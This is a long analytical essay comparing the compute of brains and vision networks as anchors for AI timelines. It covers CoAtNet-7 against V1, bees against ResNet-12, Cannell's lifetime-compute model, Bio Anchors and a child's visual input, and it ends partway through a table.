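A forum post, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, makes the same argument with a much larger network and a smaller piece of brain. CoAtNet-7, an image classifier with 2.5 billion parameters, takes 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP per image. At ten images per second that comes to 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The post matches this to V1, which it credits with 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Multiplying by 86 billion ÷ 280 million, or 307, gives 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. (A second calculation in the post spreads the network's training over 18 years of life and reports 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but its inputs actually give about 10¹⁷.)

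The author conservatively chose V1 alone to leave out mental processes that no algorithm covered. But V1 neurons respond mostly to simple features, such as lines and edges at particular angles, which a classifier detects in its early layers. The top layers of such networks better predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. A complete classifier, which also identifies objects, therefore corresponds to the whole chain of areas, and matching it to V1 alone overstates the computation needed for the rest of the brain. With Carlsmith's 1 to 10 billion neurons for the entire visual cortex, the estimate falls to between 2 × 10¹⁴ and 2 × 10¹⁵.

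The neuron count for V1 may also be too low. Carlsmith cites two recent counts in chimpanzees that imply about 0.7 billion and 1.4 billion neurons, and the human brain is larger.

Any single area of cortex is a doubtful anchor. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister, a neuroscientist who studies the retina, doubts that researchers will manage to assign an understandable job to each small piece of the brain, because the pieces are so heavily interconnected. The retina's job is easier to identify because it supplies all of the brain's visual input. Moravec's anchor, the retina, is better than V1 in this respect, though it does much less of what people call seeing.

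Scaling by neuron count gives a factor of 307, mostly because of the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass. The cerebellum matters most for coordinating movement and has little to do with recognising pictures. Scaling by volume instead gives a factor of about 100, since V1 is about 1% of the brain.

None of these choices matters as much as the choice of network:

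| Network | Part of the brain | Scaled by | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAtNet-7 | V1, 280 million neurons | Neurons | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| CoAtNet-7 | V1, 1% of volume | Volume | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| CoAtNet-7 | Visual cortex, 1 to 10 billion neurons | Neurons | 2 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| EfficientNet-B2 | V1, 280 million neurons | Neurons | 3 × 10¹² |

EfficientNet-B2 uses 1/2,600 as much compute per image as CoAtNet-7, and writers have described both kinds of system as roughly human-level. CoAtNet-7 is a state-of-the-art system, so its compute use partly reflects how much its makers were willing to spend on accuracy. EfficientNet-B2 is therefore a better starting point for estimating the least compute that human-level vision requires, though the estimate also has to consider what the network lacks.

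After collecting the data, the author came to doubt the whole comparison. CoAtNet-7 processes still images of about 250,000 pixels, whereas the eye has 120 million rods, the cells that detect dim light. The visual system also combines blurred fragments from successive glances and follows how a scene changes over time. The author knew of no algorithm that came close to people at either task.

### Bees in a maze

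Bees get around part of this problem, since researchers can give them a task and score the answers. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had claimed in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of compute. Eleni Shor, who posts as guicost, tested this claim during an internship there, in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?*

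The bees' results come from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A bee entered a maze, saw a sample picture, and flew into a second chamber. From there it could see four more pictures on the far wall of a third chamber. The tube at the matching picture led to sugar solution. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. During three days of training, which gave each bee about 80 rewards, the match was always an exact copy of the sample. In the hardest test, the match was a different picture from the same category.

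The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. This is impressive because nobody had trained them to recognise categories. The experimenters kept rewarding correct choices during the tests because the bees might otherwise have given up, so a little of the score may reflect what the bees learned during testing.

For the machine, Shor chose the network ResNet-12 with a simple classifier on top. The test was CIFAR-FS, a few-shot benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel images in which the network sees one labelled example of each of five categories and then classifies new images. It scored 72.8%, the lowest of the models listed for that benchmark, and Shor picked it because it was closest to the bees. The best models scored about 90%. The bees chose among four options and the network among five, so to compare them Shor treated each classifier as a set of yes-or-no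 detectors with a fixed error rate. By that conversion, the bees' 60% is equivalent to about 55% on the machine's test.

| | Bees | ResNet-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on own test | 60%, four choices | 72.8%, five choices |
| Score converted to five choices | about 55% | 72.8% |
| Picture size | about 20 × 20 pixels as the bee sees it | 32 × 32 pixels |
| Compute per decision | 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 2 × 10⁷ FLOP |

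The estimate of the bees' compute uses Carlsmith's method of counting synapses. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. Each synapse receives about 0.3 signals per second, and each signal takes 10 FLOP, which makes 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. Computing when each neuron fires adds 10⁴ FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for all of them. Shor assigned a third of the sum, about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, to the mushroom bodies, the part of the bee's brain most involved in learning, and assumed that a choice takes five seconds. This gives 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per choice.

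Shor concluded that the network used compute about a thousand times more efficiently than the bees, though the bees learned new tasks from far fewer examples. The efficiency gap is not much larger than Carlsmith's uncertainty about brains, so Shor read the result as broad support for using brains as anchors. Taken at face value, the result would move Cotra's median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2035, but Shor suggested 2045 because the comparison was so uncertain.

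The uncertainty is, if anything, larger than that. Carlsmith's ranges are 0.1 to 1 signal per second, 1 to 100 FLOP per signal and 10² to 10⁶ FLOP/s per neuron. The bees would use about 17 times as much compute as the network if every low value is right, and about 90,000 times as much if every high value is. At Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, the ratio would be about 80. The five seconds is also a guess, and Shor calls it somewhat arbitrary.

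The network's figure is also an estimate, which Shor scaled from a related network by depth and image size. This scaling leaves out layer width, and wider layers would require more computation.

A bigger problem is that the two estimates use different methods. For the network, Shor estimated the operations it performs, while the bee's figure is an estimate of the computation needed to simulate the parts of its brain. Carlsmith shows how the second method can go wrong by applying it to a V100 chip. The chip has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at 10⁹ clock cycles per second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the chip's real capacity. An overestimate a fraction of that size for the bee would eliminate the network's advantage. The bee's figure could also be too low, since some biologists suspect that neurons do far more than simple models capture.

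### What the commenters disputed

One commenter asked whether even a perfect learner would do badly on the test, given so few examples and so little detail in the pictures. If so, the bees' and machines' scores would both be close to a low ceiling. Shor replied that the best models reached about 90% on CIFAR-FS, whose images have a similar resolution, and that both bees and machines had done well compared with chance. The commenter answered that every task of this kind has some ceiling below 100%.

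The reply works for the machine's test but less well for the bees'. Shor noticed that the bees scored about 60% even when the match was an exact copy of the sample, a task that requires no knowledge of categories. Poor eyesight is the likely cause. Shor estimated that a bee's eye resolves about 100 by 100 pixels over its whole field of view, so each picture in the maze would cover only about 20 by 20. Better learning could not have helped much with pictures the bees could barely tell apart, so their score reflects their eyesight more than what their brains can do with a clear picture.

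The same commenter pointed out that engineers can cut the compute of networks like ResNet-12 at least tenfold with little loss of accuracy. They can store numbers with fewer digits, compress the model, or skip connections whose weights are close to zero, if the hardware supports it. Shor did not dispute this and asked for references. A tenfold cut would widen the gap to about 10,000, although using fewer digits simplifies each operation without reducing the number of operations.

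Another comment suggests why comparing the shrunken network with a bee may be unfair. Engineers can strip a network down to this one task, which nobody can do to a bee. If a bee had to do only this task to survive, evolution would probably have found a way to do it with far fewer neurons.

Rohin Shah, who writes a newsletter on AI alignment, developed this into the most serious objection. Bees use their eyes to detect movement and judge distance as well as to tell pictures apart. They may also cope better with unfamiliar kinds of image, such as stylised drawings. A bee that recognises the right picture 90% of the time might fly to it only 60% of the time because it sometimes wants to do something else. Another commenter recalled that bees were bad at abstract shapes, but Shor agreed with Shah on this point and cited experiments in which bees sorted abstract patterns well.

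Shah made what he called a wild guess that these considerations reduce the gap by a factor of 50. The comparison would then suggest that a transformative AI system needs about 20 times less compute than a human brain, instead of 1,000 times less. His guess fits reasonably well with Carlsmith's figures for the visual cortex. If only 0.3% to 10% of the mushroom bodies' work went into the picture task, the gap between bee and network would shrink from a factor of 1,000 to between 3 and 100.

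The remaining complaint was that Shor had compared only inference, when most of a network's compute goes into training. Nobody in the thread calculated a comparison that included training. Including it would certainly narrow the gap, since ResNet-12 had to train on a large set of other images before it could learn a new category from one example.

### Whether movement replaces computation

Unlike a network, a bee flies past a picture and sees one part after another. If that movement helps it perceive the picture, the bee may need less computation than a stationary viewer with the same eyes.

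*A neuromorphic model of active vision* (2025) simulates the bee's visual system. The simulated bee scans a pattern from left to right and takes in five overlapping patches, each 75 by 75 pixels and 15 pixels further along than the last. Its eye has 5,625 light receptors, which feed a first layer of 625 neurons and then a second layer of 250. Each neuron in the third layer receives signals from five neurons in the second, delayed so that the signals from all five patches arrive together. Such a neuron might respond strongly only when a vertical bar crosses the view from left to right, so the network recognises patterns partly by the order in which their parts appear.

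The researchers first exposed the model to natural images without reward. The third-layer neurons came to respond to bars at different angles, and fewer of them were active at once. Shuffled versions of the images did not have this effect. The researchers then trained 20 simulated bees to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, with 100 exposures to each. They varied which part of the pattern the bees scanned and how fast. The model performed well on this and other patterns from real experiments. The journal's editors called the evidence solid but noted that deliberate simplifications limit how closely the model resembles a real bee.

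Moving the eye clearly reduces the number of receptors the model needs. Five overlapping patches cover a strip 135 pixels wide and 75 high, so seeing the whole strip at once would require 10,125 receptors instead of 5,625. Movement does not obviously reduce the number of operations. The moving eye takes 5 × 5,625 = 28,125 readings, nearly three times as many as a single look at the whole strip, and the layers behind it have to process every patch. Movement lets a small circuit replace a larger one by running several times, which lowers the FLOP/s a brain needs without necessarily lowering the FLOP per decision. Showing that it reduces total operations would require counting them in both this model and an equally accurate stationary network.

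If each of the 625 neurons connects to each of the 250, that stage of the model takes about 1.6 million FLOP for a full scan at one pass per patch, less than a tenth of what ResNet-12 uses for one image. Simulating the individual nerve signals would take more computation. Telling two crossed lines apart is also a much easier task than recognising a landscape.

Scanning also affects the comparison in the bee experiment. Shor's figure of 20 by 20 pixels describes a single view from a fixed position, and a moving eye can pick up detail that a still eye of the same resolution misses. Fruit flies seem to do this with tiny movements of their light receptors. The five seconds of brain activity also covered many looks, while the network had only one. At ten looks per second, the rate Carlsmith uses for people, a bee would get 50 looks in that time and use about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP for each. That is 20 times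 what the network uses per image, instead of 1,000 times.

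## Can the compute of a lifetime's learning date human-level vision?

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, forecast that machines would see as well as people in about 2024, give or take three years. He compared the compute used to train a network with the operations a brain performs while growing up. Within that period, machines did match trained people at naming objects in photographs. But his model implies that human vision requires about 10²⁴ FLOP, and counting nerve signals differently lowers that figure to 10²². The best-known rival method, from 2020, gives a range of 2 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ FLOP for the same ability.

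### Operations per step times steps

Cannell's model has one variable. He proposed that the capability of a brain or a network depends mainly on

P = C × T

where C is the number of operations per step and T the number of steps in training. For a network, P is its training compute. For a brain, it is lifetime compute, the operations the brain performs from birth to maturity. The claim covers only learners with flexible and efficient designs, and with storage roughly in proportion to the data they take in. Cannell chose eight brains or parts of brains and nine networks, and argued that sorting them by P also sorts them by intelligence.

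In his estimate, a honey bee has 10⁹ synapses, each operating 100 times per second, and matures in about ten days, or 10⁶ seconds. That gives 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁶ = 10¹⁷ operations.

For the human brain, Cannell multiplied 10¹⁶ operations per second by 10⁹ seconds, about 30 years, to get 10²⁵ operations. He then scaled this figure down to the owl monkey's visual cortex. The monkey's brain has about 1% of the capacity of a human brain and matures in a tenth of the time, and he counted the visual cortex as a tenth of the brain. This gives 10²⁵ × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10²¹ operations.

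CLIP's training went through 400 million captioned images 32 times. At 10¹¹ FLOP per image, that comes to (4 × 10⁸) × 32 × 10¹¹ = 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about the same as for the monkey.

| System | P, in Cannell's table |
|---|---|
| Honey bee, whole brain | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, image classifier (2012) | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard, whole brain | 10¹⁹ |
| Deep Speech 2, speech transcription | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| CLIP, largest image model | 10²¹ |
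| Owl monkey, visual cortex | 10²¹ |
| Cat, whole brain | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven, whole brain | 2 × 10²² |
| Human, whole brain | 10²⁵ |

Cannell extended the trend in the training compute of large AI projects, allowing for slower progress in chips, to find when it would reach the compute estimated for each brain. It reached the bee's level between 2012 and 2016 and the raven's between 2016 and 2024, and he expected it to reach the human level between 2026 and 2032. Networks that do only part of a brain's job need less compute, so they should arrive earlier. He put bee-level vision at about 2012 and human-level vision or language at about 2024, each give or take three years.

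The date for bees was already ten years in the past, so it shows only that the model fits history. AlexNet, which used five times the bee's lifetime compute in 2012, supports that date. The window for human vision, 2021 to 2027, had also opened before Cannell published. He expected hardware to be no obstacle. By his calculation, the chips Nvidia was about to release could perform 10²⁵ operations in under 1,000 chip-years, for a few tens of millions of dollars, and a tenth of that would be enough for the visual cortex.

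### Checking the figure for CLIP

Cannell's figure for CLIP is too low. The image model is a large vision transformer with about 307 million parameters and patches 14 pixels wide. An image 224 pixels wide, a common size for such models, yields 16 × 16 = 256 patches. At 6 FLOP per parameter per patch, the total is

6 × (3.07 × 10⁸) × 256 × (1.28 × 10¹⁰) = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

Cannell lists the images as 336 pixels wide, which gives 576 patches per image and raises the total to 1.4 × 10²². Depending on the image size, CLIP's training took 5 to 11 times as much compute as he calculated, not counting the smaller network that processes the captions. Much of the difference comes from the backward pass, which triples the compute per image. His entry for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, does include the backward pass. GPT-3 has 1.7 × 10¹¹ parameters and was trained on 3 × 10¹¹ tokens (fragments of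 words), so the same rule gives 3 × 10²³, matching his table.

With the correction, CLIP, which labels still pictures, has used more compute than a cat's whole brain does in growing up. That is a problem for using compute as a measure of general intelligence, but the corrected figure fits Cannell's own opinion of CLIP fairly well. He ranked its vision above the owl monkey's and below a person's, while in his table it was level with the monkey's.

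The table has no row for the human visual cortex. Cannell attributes about 10% of most brains to vision, so vision's share of the human total is 10²⁴. That is about a thousand times his figure for CLIP but only 70 to 170 times the corrected figure.

### How to count nerve signals

The brain figures depend heavily on the rate of 100 operations per synapse per second, which Cannell describes as roughly the maximum. The average is nearer to one signal per second, or about 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole human brain. He counts these as equivalent to perhaps 10¹⁶ because most of today's networks compute every connection at every step, including those carrying no signal. This conversion is a guess, and it raises the estimate by a factor of 100. Without it, the human visual cortex performs 10²² operations while a person grows up, and CLIP's training had roughly matched that by 2021.

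Other choices matter less. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would put the visual cortex's learning compute at 10²³ FLOP. Cannell also says that classifying images occupies only about 10% of the neurons used for vision. If so, a fair comparison with an image classifier would use a tenth of the chosen estimate.

These factors move the date fairly little because training compute has been growing quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on AI forecasts, gives recent growth in the compute of frontier training runs as 3.6-fold per year. At that rate, a 100-fold increase takes 3.6 years, and Cannell's margin of three years covers an error of about 47-fold in either direction. If growth slowed to 1.4-fold per year, a 100-fold increase would take almost 14 years.

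Cannell also estimated how much data each system learned from, in bits after compression, but his method was inconsistent. He divided the raw size of the images by 100 for CLIP and AlexNet, and by 1,000 for VPT, an OpenAI network that learned to play the video game *Minecraft* from recordings. Video does compress better than separate photographs because successive frames are similar, but he used 100 for an Atari-playing network that also learned from successive frames. The inconsistency doesn't affect P, which counts operations, but it does affect his claim that successful learners have about as much storage as data, a fit he called "shockingly good". His own entry for the owl monkey's visual cortex differs from that pattern by a factor of 100, with 10¹² bits of storage and 10¹⁴ bits of data.

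### Where recent models fall on the scale

The heavily funded vision systems of 2025 and 2026 are multimodal models. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of large AI systems, estimates 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. The estimate is based on how long xAI trained the model on a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. It is 46 times Cannell's figure for the human brain and 460 times the figure for the human visual cortex.

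Most of Grok-3's training compute presumably went to text, but if even one part in 460 went to images, its visual training reached 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4, which the same table lists at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have needed to use about 5% of its compute on images to reach that level.

A dedicated vision model is much harder to scale to 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. A vision transformer with 2.5 billion parameters, the size of CoAtNet-7, takes about 4 × 10¹² FLOP to train on one image of 256 patches. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take 260 billion images, counting repeats, or 20 times as many as CLIP processed in training. Classifiers have matched the best human labellers on ImageNet with far less training.

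A model can reach a human score on photographs with less compute than Cannell's requirement, and can probably exceed that requirement and still fail at other visual tasks that people find easy. The leading multimodal models of January 2026 came out nearly a year after Grok-3 and probably used a similar amount of compute, but the best of them scored about half as high as adults on *BabyVision*'s simple visual puzzles.

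Cannell answers that compute is a constraint, and he expects many models with more compute than a human brain to fall short of general intelligence because their design, training data or objective is too narrow. That is reasonable, but it makes 2024 his date for when compute stops being the obstacle, which could be years before a machine sees like a person. Training data can matter even when the design stays the same. OpenCLIP is a public replication of CLIP that uses the same network designs but different data. As compute increases, it improves faster than the original at matching pictures to captions and more slowly at classifying pictures.

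### Ranking networks against animals

Cannell thought a committee of experts would largely agree on where each system belongs, and he saw little room for controversy about CLIP, but he cited no test given to both CLIP and an owl monkey. Disagreements about other systems suggest how large the error could be. One commenter rated Gato, a network that DeepMind trained on many tasks, below a typical lizard. Cannell, without looking up its training compute, put it closer to a raven. In his table those animals differ by a factor of 2,000, or about six years of growth at 3.6-fold per year.

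Rohin Shah objected to the ranking of VPT. Cannell had claimed that it played *Minecraft* as well as trained people. Shah, who helped organise a *Minecraft* competition for AI systems, called this "wildly false", and Cannell narrowed the claim to crafting diamond tools. Cannell still thought that VPT was at least as capable as a cat, and that the same training method could master a simulated cat's life on a similar budget.

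Shah rated VPT well below a cat because simulated worlds are far less varied than the real one, so success in them takes less ability. Shah added that VPT might have memorised players' most common strategies without being good at planning. Cannell replied that many housecats see little beyond the inside of one house, and that cats are not great at inventing strategies either.

Much the same applies to CLIP. Each of its pictures came with text, mostly written by people, while a monkey has to learn largely on its own which things belong together. A monkey, like a bee, also uses its eyes for more than recognising things, so CLIP's compute should perhaps be compared with only a fraction of 10²¹.

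### Deriving the data from the size of the model

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took a different route. The report, usually known as Bio Anchors, estimates when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose effect on the world would rival the Industrial Revolution's. It gives most of its weight to estimates that use the brain to set the size of the model and then ask how much data a network of that size needs:

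training FLOP = F × H × K × Nᵅ

F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. N is the number of parameters. The model needs K × Nᵅ data points, and Cotra sets K to 1,700 and α to 0.8 in a worked example.

H is the effective horizon length. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, a summary of Cotra's report, defines it as roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This might take years for a model that runs a company, but only one word for a model that predicts the next word. Cotra considered values from one subjective second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

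For a transformative model, her central values are 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. With a horizon of one second, the formula gives 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The result is proportional to the horizon, so her medians range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

Cotra's worked example is a much smaller model, between a bee and a mouse in size, that learns to pick up new video games as quickly as a person. It has 3 × 10⁹ parameters, uses 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and has a horizon of one hour. Cotra estimates that training it would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The printed formula has 10¹¹ where the parameter count should be, which would give 4 × 10²⁶, but her answer is right for 3 × 10⁹ parameters. With a horizon of one second, the same model would need only 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about as much as CLIP.

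### What would Bio Anchors have said about vision?

Cannell argued that Bio Anchors fails when applied to the past. He wrote that its method, applied to the milestones in his table, would imply that machines were nowhere near primate vision, let alone human vision. He blamed the scaling formula, which he found weird, and the horizon length, which he considered an arbitrary constant that makes the answer bigger. If horizon length mattered, he added, machine learning papers would already discuss it.

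Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that the formula was not weird, that the horizon length was not arbitrary, and that an idea's absence from papers proved nothing. He thought both models fitted the history of deep learning about equally well. With the inputs he preferred, Bio Anchors itself predicted transformative AI in the 2020s. But he thought the point about primate vision was a good one, because machine vision clearly worked, and he asked Cannell to work out the numbers. He said that if Cannell was right, it would be strong evidence for shorter timelines. Cannell responded by adding evidence that networks match the visual cortex, but he did not do the calculation.

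The owl monkey's visual cortex has about a thousandth of the human brain's capacity, and the human visual cortex has about a tenth. Scaling the central value of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second by these fractions gives 10¹³ for the monkey and 10¹⁵ for the human. Cotra's transformative model does about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹³ parameters. The first row below uses these values and her shortest horizon.

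| Assumptions | Owl monkey visual cortex, FLOP | Human visual cortex, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors, horizon of one second | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁹ |
| Bio Anchors, horizon of one glance (0.1 seconds) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁸ |
| The same, with an image model's ratio of compute to parameters | 5 × 10²² | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Cannell | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ |

The first row supports Cannell's complaint. If CLIP sees about as well as an owl monkey, Bio Anchors overestimates the compute by a factor of 2,000 to 4,500. A classifier gets feedback after every image, so its horizon is a single glance, but using that horizon reduces the overestimate by only a factor of ten.

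The amount of data matters more. A model the size of the human visual cortex needs 10¹⁴ data points under the formula. Viewing one per second would take more than 3 million years, while Cannell allows 30. Viewing CLIP's 12.8 billion images at ten per second would take about 40 years.

The third row adds a correction for vision. With 256 patches, a vision transformer does about 500 FLOP per parameter per image, or 5,000 per second at ten images per second. For a given amount of compute, it therefore has far fewer parameters than Cotra's transformative model and needs far less data. Cotra knew that image models do more FLOP per parameter but considered them unrepresentative of a transformative model. With the correction, the estimate for monkey vision is only about four to eight times the compute that CLIP took.

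Bio Anchors could therefore have given a respectable answer for monkey vision if someone had made both changes in 2020, but they are much easier to make after seeing the result. For human vision, even the corrected estimate is 200 times Cannell's. Grok-3's total compute is about twice the corrected estimate, but it would have had to use more than 40% of that total on images to reach the estimate.

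### Byrnes on the lifetime anchor

Bio Anchors also includes an estimate much like Cannell's, the lifetime anchor, which Cotra gives a weight of only 5%. It multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by about 30 years to get 10²⁴ FLOP for the whole brain, then multiplies by about 1,000 on the assumption that computers learn less efficiently than brains. A further adjustment against very low values brings the median to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

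The factor of 1,000 has two main justifications. Many networks already need far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and human artefacts generally compare badly with natural ones, taking perhaps 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make.

Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, objected that the comparison with artefacts counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is already an estimate of the computing speed a machine needs to do the brain's work. At 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule, such a machine uses 200 kilowatts, while a brain uses 20 watts, so the machine is already 10,000 times less efficient. Multiplying by another 1,000 for the inefficiency of artefacts would raise its power use to 200 megawatts, which makes no sense.

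He expects the right factor to be well below 1. Simulating the parts of a device can take far more compute than doing its job directly, as with Carlsmith's transistor count for the V100. For example, one line of code that computes a sine wave might replace a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm.

Byrnes's argument assumed, though he did not fully endorse this, that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep learning, and that researchers will eventually discover it. CLIP is ordinary deep learning, so it can't test his prediction, but it does offer a rough check on the factor of 1,000. At Carlsmith's rate, an owl monkey's visual cortex performs about 10²⁰ operations while the monkey grows up. Training CLIP took 60 to 140 times as many operations. If CLIP sees as well as the monkey does, deep learning is less efficient than a brain at learning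 to see, though by less than Cotra assumed.

### The error that began with an image classifier

Cotra's Bio Anchors put transformative AI at about 2050, which a retrospective in Astral Codex Ten judges to be about twenty years too late. The retrospective attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve about 1.3-fold per year, but the retrospective puts the actual rate at 3.0-fold. Growth in spending and in computation per dollar was fairly close to what she assumed.

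Cotra's main evidence came from machine vision. Hernandez and Brown had retrained six ImageNet classifiers, released between 2012 and 2019, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means efficiency improved about 1.7-fold per year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers cannot tune their methods directly to a task that no model can yet do.

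Matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019. Astral Codex Ten cites later research finding that the apparent rate of progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy tasks and hard ones, which have more improvements left to find. Human-level vision is a harder target than AlexNet, whose top-5 error was about three times that of the human annotator A1, so 1.7-fold per year may well understate progress there too. Vision may not improve as fast as 3.0-fold per year, however, since that figure describes frontier AI in general.

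The estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The corrected Bio Anchors estimate for human vision, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assumes the algorithms of 2020. Six years of progress would reduce it to 4 × 10²⁵ at 1.3-fold per year, 8 × 10²⁴ at 1.7-fold, or 3 × 10²³ at 3.0-fold, which is less than Cannell's figure.

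## How much does a person see and hear while learning to perceive?

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. To use that time as an anchor, a forecaster has to decide how many images or bytes to count for each second of sight. Plausible choices give totals from just under a million to nearly 300 million images, and published rates for the visual system give byte totals that differ by a factor of a million. The number of waking hours is uncertain by only perhaps a third.

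### From waking hours to images

Over four years, 16,000 hours comes to 11 hours a day. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) estimates that a child just over five has been awake for 99.4 million seconds, an average of 14.7 hours a day from birth. It bases this on a sleep study in which infants were awake for 11.5 hours a day in their first year and adults for 16.5. The estimate looks too high, because it implies that children between one and five sleep only about eight and a half hours a day. At 12 waking hours a day the total would be 81 million seconds, about a fifth lower.

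One way to count the images a child sees is to assume a frame rate, as for a camera. At one frame per second, a four-year-old has seen 57.6 million frames, and at five per second, 288 million. Another way is to count fixations, the pauses between the eye's jumps, since each pause gives a sharp view of a new spot. Three fixations per second gives 173 million. But fixations last from 100 to 2,000 milliseconds, depending on the viewer's age and the task, so this count could also be wrong by several-fold.

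All these counts treat a slightly different view of the same cup as a new image, and infants see the same few things much of the time. If a child saw only one new image a minute, the total by age four would be 960,000, which is smaller than ImageNet's standard training set of 1.28 million photographs. Counting five frames per second gives a total 300 times as large.

### Images seen by age five

Huber and colleagues wanted to know whether people recognise distorted pictures well because they have seen so much. If so, young children should be bad at it. They tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and asked 94 of them to identify objects in distorted pictures. The method was much like that of Geirhos and colleagues' tests of adults, but each picture stayed up for 300 milliseconds instead of 200 and the children answered by pointing. Some pictures had up to 35% of their pixels turned black or white,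 and others looked smeared.

The 4- to 6-year-olds named fewer objects than adults did even in undistorted pictures, mostly because they struggled with particular categories. They recognised 36% of the clocks, for instance, while adults recognised 97%. But as the distortion increased, their accuracy fell by nearly the same proportion as the adults' did. Each experiment included only three adults, and the test used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier studies, a choice that favours people over machines. Still, the results are good evidence that most of this robustness is in place by about age five.

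Huber and colleagues estimated how many images the children had seen by multiplying the number of seconds they had been awake by the number of fixations per second, which ranged from 2.56 at age five to 3.42 in adults. They treated the result as a maximum, then divided it by 3 for what they considered a reasonable upper estimate and by 24 for a reasonable lower one.

| Average age | Fixations so far | Images, upper estimate | Images, lower estimate |
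|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 254 million | 85 million | 10.6 million |
| 8 | 405 million | 135 million | 16.9 million |
| 11 | 571 million | 190 million | 23.8 million |
| 14 | 779 million | 259 million | 32.4 million |
| 28 | 2,024 million | 675 million | 84.3 million |

They also give a minimum of 4.2 million images by age five, which they describe as one new image a minute. But that figure is the number of fixations divided by 60, which works out to one image every 23 seconds. One image a minute would give 1.7 million.

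Of the models tested, only SWAG, a network trained on 3.6 billion images, came within two percentage points of the 13- to 15-year-olds on the more heavily distorted pictures. It went through its images twice in training, so it processed 7.2 billion, about nine times the teenagers' number of fixations and 28 times the upper estimate for the teenagers. Two networks trained only on ImageNet had processed roughly as many images as a five-year-old, counting repeats, and were 15% to 30% less robust.

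A network called BiT-M is the exception. It learned from 14 million unique images and was about as robust as a child of six or seven, who by the lower estimate has also seen about 14 million. But BiT-M went through its images 30 times, so it processed 420 million. Whether it learned as efficiently as a child depends on whether repeated images count for the network and for the child.

### LeCun's four-year-old

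Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known version of this calculation in 2024 to argue that language models miss most of what there is to learn about the world. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* he gives 16,000 waking hours and a rate of 20 megabytes per second through the optic nerve. A written version, which Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, copied out, breaks the rate into its parts:

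16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 eyes × 10⁶ nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second = 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

For text, LeCun took 10¹³ tokens, roughly all the public text on the internet, at two bytes each, which gives 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child has therefore received 58 times as much data, a factor he rounds to 50. He adds that a person would need 170,000 years to read the text, which is correct for someone reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, at three-quarters of a word per token.

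By 2026 the child no longer had a lead over text. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a talk in which LeCun put the internet's text and the child's vision at about 10¹⁴ bytes each. The text figure had risen fivefold, but the reading time had risen only to 400,000 years. At an unchanged reading speed, that implies about 2.3 times as many words and about twice as many bytes per word. The child's figure had fallen about tenfold, which amounts to one byte per nerve fibre per second instead of ten.

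The lower rate fits the measurements better. Ten bytes is 80 bits, but *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites guinea pig recordings in which two groups of retinal cells transmitted averages of 21 and 13 bits per second. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report an estimate scaled up from guinea pigs of 10⁷ bits per second for a human retina, or about 10 bits per second per cell.

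LeCun spoke of the information that reaches the child's visual cortex. By the rates in *The restless brain*, a neuroscience review, that is a very different quantity from what enters the eye:

| Where the information is counted | Rate, bits per second | Total by age four, bytes |
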